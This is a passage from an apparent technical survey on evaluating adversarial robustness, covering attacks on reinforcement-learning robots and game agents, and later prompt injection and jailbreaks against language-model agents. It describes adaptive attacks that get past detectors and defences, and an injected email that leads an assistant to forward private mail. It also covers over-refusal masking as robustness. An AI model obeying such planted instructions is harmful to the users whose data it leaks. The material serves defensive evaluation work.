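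A full grid may not be necessary. Andam and colleagues also attacked one type of agent with randomly chosen Robust SARSA settings, in batches of 7, 14, 28 and 56. No batch produced a stronger attack than the grid, but the larger ones came close. This is roughly as expected, since 56 random draws have a 94% chance of including at least one from the best 5% of settings.

The tests took about 8,292 CPU-hours per robot for six training methods, or roughly 36 minutes per attacker. That is feasible for robots controlled by very small networks. For larger agents, evaluators may have to limit themselves to a few dozen well-chosen attackers, and they should then report the search range and the number of attempts.

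The results may still slightly overstate how well the agents resist attack. Andam and colleagues trained several versions of each type of agent, chose the version that did best against the full set of attackers, and reported its results against that same set. Testing the chosen agents against new attackers would remove this bias.

### Averages can hide the attacker that works

Evaluators who test an agent against many attackers need to combine the results. Suppose ten attackers each try to make two robots fail. Robot A scores 3,000 points against nine of them and 100 against the tenth. Robot B scores 2,400 against all ten.

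| Measure | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2,710 | 2,400 |
| Median | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| Minimum | 100 | 2,400 |
| Average over the worst 20% of attackers | 1,550 | 2,400 |

Robot A leads on mean and median return, but an attacker who knows which method works can reduce its return to almost nothing. The minimum gives the best available lower bound on vulnerability because the threat model lets the attacker choose that method every time.

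The average over the worst 20% is the tail average, or CVaR, at a level of 0.2. Here it covers the two worst attackers, so Robot A gets (100 + 3,000)/2 = 1,550. Robot A's average return over its worst k attackers is 3,000 − 2,900/k. This is below 2,400 for k up to four and above it from five onwards, so the robots' ranking reverses between the worst 40% and the worst 50%.

Andam and colleagues recommend reporting both the minimum and CVaR, with a small CVaR level where a rare failure would be unacceptable. In their tests, a walker trained with the smoothness loss had a minimum of 401, while one trained with their new method, Advis, had a minimum of 2,155. The Advis walker also led when they averaged over the worst 1% of attackers. The other walker led when the average included more than the worst 2%, or about 47 attackers, because few attackers found its severe weakness.

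Unlike the minimum, CVaR can rise when evaluators add weak attackers to the test. Suppose they add 90 that leave Robot A at 3,000 and Robot B at 2,400. Robot A's minimum is still 100, but the worst 20% now consists of 20 attackers, and Robot A's average over them is 2,855. Robot A now ranks above Robot B, although it is no safer than before. The 20% has no natural meaning outside the test, because a grid of settings is not a sample of the attackers an agent will meet in use. CVaR is easiest to interpret when all the agents face the same attackers and the evaluators fix its level in advance.

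The lowest average return across attackers is more sensitive to luck. Andam and colleagues averaged 1,000 episodes per attacker. If returns have a standard deviation of about 1,000 points across episodes, each average has a standard error of about 32 points. Even if all 2,328 attackers were equally strong, the lowest average would probably fall about 110 points below the true value, so the most damaging attacker needs a second run on new episodes.

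### Testing the attack where the answer is known

Evaluators can also test an attack on a problem small enough to solve exactly. Timbers and colleagues did this with Leduc poker, which has a very small deck, and Liar's Dice, a bidding game. Their adversary combines a learned network with a search of possible continuations. Before simulating each continuation, it samples the opponent's hidden cards or dice, using the opponent's actual policy to calculate how likely each possibility is given the opponent's play so far. The researchers compared the adversary's winnings with those of an exact best response.

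| Agent under attack | How the adversary stores its estimates | Share of exploitability found, Leduc poker | Share found, Liar's Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | Table | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Random play | Neural network | 85.9% | 94.2% |
| Agent trained by reinforcement learning | Neural network | 93.3% | 96.8% |

In Leduc poker, the neural-network adversary missed 14% of the exploitability of random play. In a large game, nobody would notice the gap.

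The test works best with several agents that have different weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues compared their learned adversary with local best response in a simplified form of two-player Texas hold'em. Local best response is an older method that looks a short way ahead using a poker-specific rule of thumb. It found 99% of the exploitability of an agent that always calls, while the learned adversary found 69%. Against random play, the older method found only 65% and the learned adversary 99%. The rule of thumb assumes that the opponent will always call, which is exactly true of the first agent but far from true of random play.

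Giving an adversary more options does not necessarily make it stronger. The older method sometimes did worse when the researchers allowed it more kinds of bets, although it could have ignored the extra ones. A strong player is also not necessarily a strong adversary. In Leduc poker, a nearly unexploitable program won only 30% of what a best response would have won from the trained agent, because the program plays safely and does not adjust to its opponent's mistakes.

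Success in small games doesn't guarantee success in large ones. In chess, Timbers and colleagues' adversary learned to beat an early version of their agent but not versions with at least twice as much training. They attribute the failure to a lack of learning signal, since an adversary that never wins gets no feedback on which of its losing moves were better. The fully trained agent could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5, so a strong version of Stockfish would presumably have exposed a weakness that the learned adversary missed. Timbers and colleagues suggest first training the adversary's network on the agent's games against itself, so that it learns something about winning positions before it plays the agent. Practising against weaker versions first, as the Go adversaries did, has a similar purpose.

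A small grid can serve as the solvable problem for attacks on sensor readings. Zhang and colleagues used one in which the attacker can shift the agent's reported position by one cell. They calculated the exact worst adversary, which made the agent step into a trap repeatedly. The agent stored its policy in a table, so neural network errors did not cause its weakness. Evaluators could run a learned adversary on the same grid and check whether it does as much damage.

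### When the agent is too slow to attack

An adversary may need millions of training steps, and some agents take too long over each one. SearchBot, an agent for the seven-player board game Diplomacy, needs at least a minute per turn. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a fast network to imitate SearchBot, then trained an exploiter to play against six copies of the imitation.

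The exploiter scored at least 42% against the imitation and at least 54% against the simpler network that SearchBot starts from, where an even share would be 14.3%. These scores are lower bounds on how exploitable those two networks are, but not SearchBot. The imitation is a weaker player, and Gray and colleagues think a similar exploiter would do less well against the original. To get a valid lower bound for SearchBot, they would have to play the finished exploiter against SearchBot itself, which takes far fewer games than training does.

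Two of the world's best Diplomacy players were also invited to look for weaknesses in SearchBot. They averaged 5.7% over 35 games, each with one human against six copies of the agent. They had scored 22.5% against the simpler network, so they could find weaknesses in a related agent. But the exploiter scored much higher against that network, which suggests that human experts miss a great deal in 35 games.

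### Restarts and uninformative gradients

Many attacks follow a gradient, which shows how a small change in each sensor value would affect the attacker's objective. The search can stop at a reading that is worse for the agent than its neighbours but much less harmful than another reading elsewhere in the allowed range. Repeating the search from different random points makes it more likely to find the most harmful reading. If each start has a 10% chance of finding it, 20 independent starts have an 88% chance.

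Restarting a learned adversary means doing a full training run with a new random seed. Some Go adversaries stalled against agents that later adversaries beat, so training the same adversary for longer is not always enough. Changing the learning algorithm as well protects against a problem that affects every seed, as the results with PPO and SAC show.

Sometimes the gradient carries no useful information at all. For a robot with a single joint, the search inside the smoothness loss maximises ½(μ(ŝ) − μ(s))²/C, where μ is the intended command and C its variance. The slope is

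(μ(ŝ) − μ(s)) · μ′(ŝ)/C

At the true reading, ŝ = s, the first factor is zero, so the slope is zero too. A search that starts there will not move, however vulnerable the robot is. The usual solution is to add random noise to move the search off the starting point. Andam and colleagues found that an error in the original code for the smoothness loss made this noise far too small early in training. Other researchers had built on the same code and inherited the error.

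Comparing a gradient attack with random errors of the same size takes little computation and can show when the attack is failing. Zhang and colleagues tested a Hopper agent trained with the smoothness loss. It scored 3,705 without an attack, 2,710 when random noise altered its readings, and 3,789 under a gradient attack that used the agent's own value estimates. The gradient attack was evidently not finding harmful readings. SA-RL, which doesn't use the agent's gradients, lowered the score to 1,076.

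Evaluators can also check the attack by raising ε, the limit on how far it can change a sensor reading. A larger limit includes every false reading that the smaller one allowed, so the true worst-case return can't improve. If the measured return rises by more than chance would explain, the search is missing stronger attacks. With no limit, the attacker can show the robot any reading, and a robot that depends on its sensors should do very badly. If it doesn't, the attack is probably broken.

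When an agent's score barely changes as the attack gets stronger, the result needs more investigation. Andam and colleagues trained Half-Cheetah agents with Radial, a method that penalises the agent according to calculated limits on how far false readings can shift its actions. The chosen agent scored 4,054 without an attack. Under the Robust SARSA attack, it scored 4,035 at ε = 0.05 and 4,028 at ε = 0.15. These results alone could mean that the gradients were uninformative. But SA-RL does not use them, and the most damaging of its 600 attackers still left the agent with 4,037. The agent is therefore much more likely to be robust within the threat model, although SA-RL could have failed for a different reason.

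### Limits from above

An upper bound on vulnerability requires a proof that covers every allowed adversary. Suppose a robot earns 1,000 points without an attack and 900 under the best known attack, and a proof guarantees at least 300 under any allowed attack. The attack shows that the robot's vulnerability is at least 100 points, and the proof shows that it is at most 700. A better attack or a tighter proof may narrow this range.

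One way to build such a proof is to follow the whole range of possible sensor readings through the agent's network. The program starts with each sensor's lowest and highest allowed values and calculates limits on each layer's output in turn. The final limits include every action an attacker could cause, but may also include many that no attacker could cause.

Suppose a sensor value x lies between −1 and 1, two neurons both copy it, and the output is the first neuron minus the second. The output is always zero, but a program that tracks only the range of each neuron calculates that it lies between −2 and 2. Such errors can build up from layer to layer, so the calculated limits may be very loose even for a safe network. Tighter methods track how neurons depend on each other, but they need more computing.

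Andam and colleagues compared proven limits with search results while training a robot. The proven limit on how much the action could change was far above the largest change a ten-step search found. A different search found larger changes in a single step, so part of the gap came from the first search being weak. The true maximum lies between the best search result and the proven limit.

A tight limit on how much an attack can change each action still has to be converted into a limit on return. The general bound based on the total variation distance is informative only when action probabilities barely change. A more direct argument applies to an agent that takes one definite action for each reading. Suppose a proof shows that no allowed false reading would change the agent's action at any step of an unattacked episode. Under attack, the agent then takes the same first action and reaches the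 same second state, where its action is again unchanged, and so on to the end, so no allowed attack can alter that episode.

Suppose each of 100 test episodes scores 1,000 points without an attack, and such a proof covers 80 of them. If no episode can score below zero, the average under attack over all 100 can't fall below 800, so the vulnerability is at most 200, apart from sampling error. But a single step without a proof leaves the rest of the episode uncovered. The argument also works much better for agents that choose among a few actions than for walking robots, whose joint commands shift slightly with almost any change in the sensor readings.

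Randomised smoothing provides a proof of this kind for networks that are too large for tight range calculations. The program adds random noise to many copies of an observation and takes whichever action the network chooses most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the leading action wins with probability p, no change shorter than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed choice. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared components. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, R is about 0.64.

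Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, uses this calculation for four simulated robots navigating to their goals on a small grid. He warns that the proof applies to the smoothed policy, while the robots in use follow the ordinary one. He also reports R as an average over many observations, which can hide one where a very small change is enough.

The proof also measures a change by its total length, whereas the attacks limit how much each number can change. Each robot's observation has 75 numbers, and the strongest attacks can alter each by up to 0.2, giving a total length of up to 0.2 × √75, or about 1.73. With σ = 0.5, a proof that covers every such change requires the leading action to win in about 99.97% of noisy copies. Confirming this with 95% confidence for one observation would take roughly 11,000 copies, all leading to the same action.

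In Ahmed's experiments, robots without a defence reached their goals 95.8% of the time, but only 2.5% of the time under the most damaging of 21 attack settings. The best defence raised the 2.5% to 77.5%. The attacks were random sensor noise and gradient searches that try to change the robot's next action. None was trained to find the changes that would do the most harm later, and the multi-step gradient search used a single random start. Stronger attacks might therefore reduce the 77.5% considerably, and the certificate for the smoothed policy doesn't rule out a drop to zero.

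## Language-model agents under fixed and adaptive prompt injection

Evaluators of language-model agents have to rely mostly on attacks, because proofs about small changes to an observation don't cover planted text. The results depend greatly on whether those attacks adapt to the agent under test.

### How hostile text reaches the agent

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise their unread emails. The language model receives the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. It then writes an action, which may include a call to a tool such as an email reader. If it does, the surrounding software runs the call and appends the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next action. The episode ends when the model writes an action without a tool call.

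He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, write the text available at step t as

H_t = (s, u, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

Here s is the standing instructions, u is the user's request, the a's are the agent's earlier actions, and the o's are the tool results. Anyone who can email the user can write part of a tool result, and that text stays in H_t for the rest of the episode.

Current models don't reliably separate the user's instructions from sentences in an email that look like instructions. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which an attacker's email leads the assistant to forward the user's private emails to the attacker.

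### What a fixed benchmark scores

AgentDojo, the benchmark behind most of the results below, simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel service and a bank. Each attacked case pairs a user's task with a task that the attacker wants done. A fixed attack inserts text written in advance into a tool result. At the end of the episode, software checks which of the two tasks the agent completed. Evaluators then calculate three rates:

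- The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the attacker's task.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task.
- Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it.

One episode can count towards both of the first two rates, since an agent may summarise the emails and forward them as well.

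A few fixed templates, like any limited set of attacks, give only a lower bound on the share of cases in which some injection would succeed. Once the templates are public, a developer can train an agent to resist them, which lowers the measured share without necessarily lowering the true share.

The number of attempts also matters. Many adaptive attacks try about 250 injections in each case, and the case counts as hijacked if any of them works. Suppose a fixed injection works 1% of the time, independently on each attempt. One attempt per case would hijack the agent in 1% of cases, while 250 attempts would hijack it in 92%, without using any feedback. Real attempts are far from independent, because an agent that ignores a sentence once will probably ignore it again. Still, measuring the benefit of feedback requires a comparison with an attack that makes as many attempts and ignores their results.

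### How an attacker learns from its attempts

*The Attacker Moves Second* describes a loop common to most adaptive attacks:

1. Propose several candidate injections.
2. Run the agent on each one and score the result.
3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Update the way of proposing new ones, and repeat.

In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), one language model rewrites the injection in several ways. A second model scores how close each version brought the agent to completing the attacker's task, and the search drops low-scoring versions. A genetic search instead keeps a varied collection of injections and produces new ones from it over many generations.

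Both searches change only the text and leave the attacking model's weights fixed. The model improves its next attempt by reading the results of earlier ones. This resembles retraining on recent transitions, because the record of each attempt shows what the attacker did, how the agent responded and how well the attack worked. Like stored transitions, these records can go out of date when the developer updates the agent.

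These searches may carry less over from one attack to the next than retraining does. An adversary trained against a walking robot stores what it has learned in its weights and can use it in many positions. A text search may produce one injection that works in one case, and the attacking model is no better prepared for the next case unless someone gives it the earlier results.

Some attackers do update their weights. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, trained an attacking model called RL-Hammer by reinforcement learning, because several defences had held up well against static attacks. For each of the attacker's tasks, the model writes a group of injections. An injection earns r = 1 if it hijacks the agent and r = 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes an injection more or less likely according to its advantage:

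A = (r − mean of r in the group) / (standard deviation of r in the group)

If two of eight injections succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, they all have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. The chess adversary that never won had the same problem. A judge that gives partial credit helps because near misses then score higher than complete failures.

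He and colleagues point out that researchers use "adaptive" to mean either that the attacker knows how the defence works or that the attacker learns from repeated attempts. These properties can occur separately, since a search can learn from hundreds of attempts without any information about the defence, and an attacker who knows the defence can write one injection and never revise it.

### Attacks built for a particular defence

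*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences against an attacker who had the agent's weights and full knowledge of the defence. The tests used 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark that checks whether an agent calls a tool the attacker chose. Three of the defences flag suspicious text. Three change the prompt by warning the model, marking off the tool result or repeating the user's request after it. One paraphrases the outside text, and one fine-tunes the agent on injections it has already resisted.

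The attack adds a string of characters to a plain injection. A gradient-guided search chooses the string to reduce

L_attack = −log P(the model starts to call the attacker's tool)

To evade a detector, the search reduces αL_attack + (1 − α)L_detect, where L_detect is low when the detector classifies the text as harmless. A fine-tuned detector flagged 61% of the plain injections. After the search, it flagged 1% of the injections aimed at one agent and 10% of those aimed at the other.

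Plain injections succeeded 56% of the time against the first agent, built on the small model Vicuna-7B, when it had no defence, and only 12% of the time after fine-tuning. Against the second agent, built on Llama3-8B, they succeeded 9% of the time without a defence and less often with one. When Zhan and colleagues adapted the attack to each defence, it succeeded in more than 50% of test cases against every defence they tried on either agent.

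The Llama agent therefore did much worse with a defence under the adapted attack than without one under the plain attack. The 9% comes from plain injections, and an optimised attack on the undefended agent would probably have done better too, so the comparison doesn't show that the defences made the agent weaker.

Such a search also takes a lot of computation. *The Attacker Moves Second* gives a typical limit of 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries to find a string of 20 tokens (short pieces of text). Because the search needs the agent's weights, an outsider can't run it directly on a closed model.

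*The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 defences, including some against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get forbidden output. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computation and chose the method they expected to work best against each defence. Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

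One of those defences adds markers around text, and another repeats the user's request. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The researchers also ran a competition in which over 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second. The researchers checked the attacks by hand to make sure that none relied on a scoring error of the kind that prolonged Go games could have exploited.

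These results are strong evidence that the original tests were too weak. They can't be used to rank the defences, because the benchmarks differ, and they don't show which defence takes the most effort to break. A defence that takes a day of computation to break might still be useful against an attacker who has only an hour, although *The Attacker Moves Second* argues that such a delay shouldn't count as real security.

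Training the attacker's weights can also work against closed models. *PISmith (2026)* reports a 95% success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, on which every static attack failed. It gives separate rates for one attempt and for ten, which can differ greatly. For example, an attack that succeeds on 26% of independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) also tested an undefended agent under adaptive attack, which makes the effect of a defence easier to see. They used jailbreaks and an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Prewritten adversarial prompts succeeded 25.6% of the time without a defence and 8.2% with Llama Guard 3, a model that screens text. With the guard, the success rate of X-Teaming, an adaptive attack, fell from 50% to 39.9%, and that of AutoDAN-Turbo, another adaptive attack, fell from 98.0% to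 97.9%. The guard therefore cut the success rate of prewritten prompts by about two thirds, X-Teaming's by a fifth and AutoDAN-Turbo's by almost nothing.

Le and colleagues' own defence learns during use. After each harmful episode, a language model writes a rule about what went wrong, and the software adds relevant rules to the agent's instructions in later episodes. This lowered the two adaptive success rates to 7.8% and 17.8%. The rules change the agent's behaviour without changing its weights, so the attacker faces an agent that keeps changing. Freezing the rules and continuing the attack would show how robust any one version is, as it would for the radio agent that switched between policies.

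### One injection for many users

An attacker who wants to reach thousands of people may not be able to write a separate injection for each one. Shi and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, therefore look for injections that work across many conversations. The attacker doesn't know a particular user's request x or private information p, and looks for the injection d that maximises

average over x and p of A(x, p, d)

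A is 1 if the model calls a function that sends p to the attacker in the correct format, and 0 otherwise. The attacker develops the injection on invented conversations and secrets, and the evaluators measure its success on new ones. In some attacks, the attacker sees only the model's output, while in others the attacker can also estimate the model's output probabilities.

A single injection used on everyone can succeed less often than an injection chosen for each person, much like the attack that crashed the car only in fog. A low success rate for the general attack is therefore weak evidence about how well an attack targeted at one person would work.

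Shi and colleagues first tested defences such as paraphrasing and screening with fixed attacks, then adapted the attacks to the defences. They found that slightly modified attacks could get past many of the defences that had done well against the fixed ones. They continuously run a suite of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini, so they don't rely on an outdated adversary.

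Google DeepMind's researchers also fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on adversarial examples. This made it harder to attack without a noticeable loss on other tasks, but they don't consider such training a sufficient defence by itself. Their tests attack the model directly, without the extra safeguards in Google's products, so attack success rates against those products could differ.

### A rise measured on different cases

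*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) directly compares fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defences, using an agent built on the small model Qwen3-4B. For each defence, the researchers took the highest attack success rate among the fixed attacks and the highest among six adaptive attacks. Averaged over the defences, these rates were 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks.

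The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, because running every adaptive attack on the full set would have required too many resources. The researchers chose those 40 because they were vulnerable. The comparison therefore changes both the attack and the cases, and the choice of cases alone could produce a large rise in attack success.

Suppose a fixed attack hijacks an undefended agent in 200 of 420 cases, and a defence blocks it in 109 of those 200. The attack still works in 91 cases, or 21.7% of the full set. If evaluators then draw 40 cases at random from the 200, the same attack would work in about 18 of them, or 45%. The measured success rate would rise even though the attack had not been adapted.

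However, the choice of cases probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against three defences that did well against fixed attacks. In the invented example, a defence that a fixed attack beats in 25 of the 420 cases (6%) would fail in only about 5 of the 40, whereas a 50% rate would mean failing in 20. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would take very little computation and would show how much of the rise comes from adaptation.

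He et al. attribute the weakness partly to defences that check whether text looks like an injection. An attacker can keep the same goal and reword the text until it no longer looks suspicious. Their defence trains the agent to check whether each planned tool call serves the user's request, which the attacker can't rewrite. In their tests, each of the six adaptive attacks succeeded against this defence in fewer than 10% of cases.

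A detector can also use the request. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) present one that measures how much each sentence changes a numerical representation of the request and the surrounding text. They trained it partly on paraphrased injections, which take much less computation to produce than attacks optimised against the detector, and tested it on AutoDojo, a benchmark that generates new attacks for each defence. They warn against training on attacks from such a benchmark because the detector would probably overfit to them.

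### More successful attacks, weaker agents

Developers also use automated attackers to find injections that work, then retrain the agent on those injections so that it ignores them. *PIPETTE* (He et al.) found that training against the attacker with more successes often produced the weaker agent.

RL-Hammer and PISmith ran for 250 training steps on 560 practice cases. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75% of the cases and collected 7,132 working injections, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. Against the Llama model, PISmith's lead in working injections was much smaller, at 1,783 to 1,671.

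He and colleagues then retrained each agent on each collection in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the agent to copy the actions it would have taken without the injection. Reinforcement learning rewards it for completing the user's task without completing the attacker's. They tested the retrained agents on 40 AgentDojo cases with three new attacks: one fixed attack, TAP with up to 250 attempts per case, and a genetic search with up to 248. The table shows the result of the most successful attack.

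| Agent and retraining method | Cases hijacked out of 40, RL-Hammer data | Cases hijacked out of 40, PISmith data | Unattacked tasks completed, RL-Hammer / PISmith data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 54.6% / 60.8% |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 49.5% / 53.6% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 29.9% / 25.8% |
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 15.5% / 16.5% |

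Training on PISmith's data produced the weaker agent in three of the four setups, but only one difference is large. The others are one or two cases, which could easily be chance. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* adds that simple attacks had already succeeded in these 40 cases against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates measure vulnerability only at known weak spots. The results are enough to reject the idea that more successful attacks always make better training data, but too few to show that they usually make worse data.

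The large difference may arise because the attacking model repeats itself. It earns the same reward for using one attack a thousand times as for finding a thousand different attacks, so once one works, training does little to make it find others. The agent then learns to resist many versions of one attack, much as a robot trained against a single adversary learns to resist only that one.

PISmith and RL-Hammer both encourage their attackers to vary their injections, but neither measures variety in strategy. PISmith reduces this encouragement when the attacker's success rate passes a threshold. RL-Hammer rewards differences in the text, and its attacker earned that reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text while using the same trick.

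To measure the repetition, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details of the particular task. They converted the descriptions to vectors, the columns of a matrix X, and looked for a smaller set of basic strategies D that could rebuild them:

minimise ½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

Γ records how much of each strategy goes into each description. The second term, weighted by α, favours explanations that use only a few strategies. A language model then rated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the strategies in D explained a set of attacks from outside the collection.

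If an attacker keeps discovering useful strategies, this score should rise as the attacker's collection grows. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stopped rising or fell slightly after the first two of nine stages.

He and colleagues give their own attacker an extra reward equal to 1 minus the score when an injection succeeds, and nothing extra when it fails. They update D during training but keep the old strategies in it. If D held only the latest strategies, the attacker could return to an older one and earn the novelty reward again. The attacker's final scores were about 0.60 and 0.77.

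This attacker also collected the largest number of successful injections, 8,299 on Qwen and 2,112 on Llama. The agents trained on its data had the fewest hijacked cases in all four setups, between one and eight out of 40, so a large collection can be good training data. But the collections differ in size and sampling as well as variety, and nobody has checked the model's ratings against human judgement. He and colleagues accept that lack of variety may not be the only cause.

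A fixed test can hide a large difference between two good defences. The complete PIPETTE method also uses a new way to retrain the agent. On the larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, fixed AgentDojo attacks had average success rates of 0.48% against PIPETTE and 0.52% against SecOPD, an earlier training method. Under the genetic search, the rates were 5% for PIPETTE and 30% for SecOPD. Both defences were tested on the same 40 cases, so the choice of cases can't explain this difference, though it can raise both rates.

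Those searches used a small attacking model with 4 billion parameters and no instructions specific to PIPETTE. He and colleagues also didn't train a new attacking model against the finished agents, the step that revealed the weaknesses in the retrained versions of KataGo. They expect such a model would succeed too rarely at first to learn much. The Go adversaries avoided this problem by training against weaker versions of KataGo, and an attacker could try the same with checkpoints from the agent's retraining.

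### When refusing looks like robustness

An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but, as Le and colleagues note, is useless. Refusal is a particular problem in tests of prompt injection, because the user has made a legitimate request. The attacker has still done harm if one hostile email stops the assistant from summarising the other twenty.

Under one fixed attack on Qwen3-4B, PromptGuard, which discards any tool result it flags, kept attack success low but made the agent much less useful. The attacker's task succeeded in 0.24% of cases with PromptGuard and 1.43% with PIPETTE. But the agent completed the user's task in 16% of cases with PromptGuard, compared with 58% with PIPETTE and 32% with no defense.

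Utility under attack can mislead in the opposite direction, since it includes episodes in which the agent also obeys the attacker. Let S be the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task and doesn't complete the attacker's. If a study gives only utility under attack, U, and the attack success rate, R, then

U − R ≤ S ≤ min(U, 1 − R)

For Qwen3.6-27B under the genetic search, this gives:

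| Defence | Attacker's task completed (R) | User's task completed (U) | Only the user's task completed (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 97.5% | 27.5% to 30% |
| SecOPD | 30% | 92.5% | 62.5% to 70% |
| PIPETTE | 5% | 90% | 85% to 90% |

The undefended agent has the highest utility under attack but by far the lowest share of safe completions. Reporting S directly would avoid the problem.

An agent can also look robust because it lacks skill. Among the retrained Llama agents, those trained with supervised fine-tuning were hijacked in fewer cases than those trained with reinforcement learning. But the supervised agents completed only about 16% of unattacked tasks, compared with 40% before retraining. Some of their apparent resistance may come from being less able to complete any task, including the attacker's. Shi and colleagues found that models better at following instructions are sometimes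 easier to attack, and they warn against treating a model's inability to follow instructions as security.

Refusing a harmful request is the right response to a jailbreak, but a comparison of models still has to account for how often each one answers. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three of Anthropic's Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests, using two attacks. One was TAP, which in this study rewrote the user's request. The other used a persuasion technique to reframe each request once, without feedback. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the response harmful.

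| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that drew a response | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP success, all requests | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| TAP success, answered requests only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion success, all requests | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Persuasion success, answered requests only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Success of both attacks combined, all requests | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

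(The response rates appear to cover both attacks together, so dividing by them doesn't exactly reproduce the other rows.)

Under TAP, Fable 5 looks much more robust than Opus 4.8 when the rate includes every request. The two are nearly equal among the requests that each model answered, so most of the apparent improvement comes from answering less often. Answering less often still reduces harmful output, but Franco used only harmful requests, so the results don't show how many harmless requests Fable 5 would also decline. If a developer made such a model more willing to answer, much of the protection against TAP might disappear.

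On persuasion, however, Fable 5 remains much more resistant than Opus 4.8 after the adjustment, so refusal to answer can't account for most of that difference. Both adjusted comparisons are imperfect because the models answered different sets of requests.

Franco also tried six fixed ways of disguising a request on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, with 46,956 attempts against each model. They succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8 and 17 times against Fable 5. The fixed methods therefore succeeded on at most 1.0% of the requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5, assuming each success involved a different request. An evaluator who used only these methods would have missed most of the weakness that TAP found.

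Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three models, and both attacks succeeded most often against it. A developer therefore can't assume that a new release is as robust as the old one. The size of the decline in robustness is less certain, because Franco tested Fable 5.1 months later with a newer attacking model and, for TAP, a different model to guide the search. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the rise in success rate from 2.7% to 8.2% comes from the target and how much from the attacker.

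## An evaluation protocol for finding hidden vulnerability

An evaluation can miss a vulnerability because its adversaries are weak, or exaggerate one because an adversary got lucky. The protocol below is meant to limit both errors. Much of it adapts advice that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) gave for image classifiers in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They warn that no checklist guarantees a good evaluation, and that following one blindly is likely to do harm.

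All the steps use the same example, whose details and figures are invented. A developer has trained a simulated warehouse robot to carry boxes across a busy floor, steering by 24 laser distance readings. During training, the robot also faced an adversary that learned to falsify those readings. By the end of training, the robot delivered 97% of its boxes on time without the adversary, and hit something on only 1% of trips against it.

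### Fix the threat model

The evaluators begin by writing down what the adversary may do. It may shift each distance reading by up to 5 cm at every step. It knows the robot's network and training method but can't predict the random numbers the robot draws during a trip. The evaluators can use up to 1,000 CPU-hours in total to build adversaries, including the ones that fail. An attack succeeds if the robot hits anything, and the evaluators record late deliveries separately.

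Carlini and colleagues point out that without a threat model, a claim of robustness tends to be either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Writing down the limit early also stops the evaluators from choosing 5 cm after seeing the robot fail at 6 cm.

Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defence may still rely on a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Random numbers that a robot draws afresh on each trip meet both conditions. A fixed, secret offset in every steering command fails the second, because an attacker could find it by comparing the robot's commands with the expected ones.

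The evaluators also need to test the scoring rule. *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (2026) describes a score meant to measure how well a model's legal argument held up against an opponent's rebuttal. The score counted citations of the correct legal authorities. But a strong opponent cites the law that supports the other side, so the rebuttal had almost no effect on the score. The researchers found the fault by checking two cases manually, before they had wasted days of training. For the warehouse robot, the evaluators could stage a few collisions and check that the software counts them.

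### Freeze the agent

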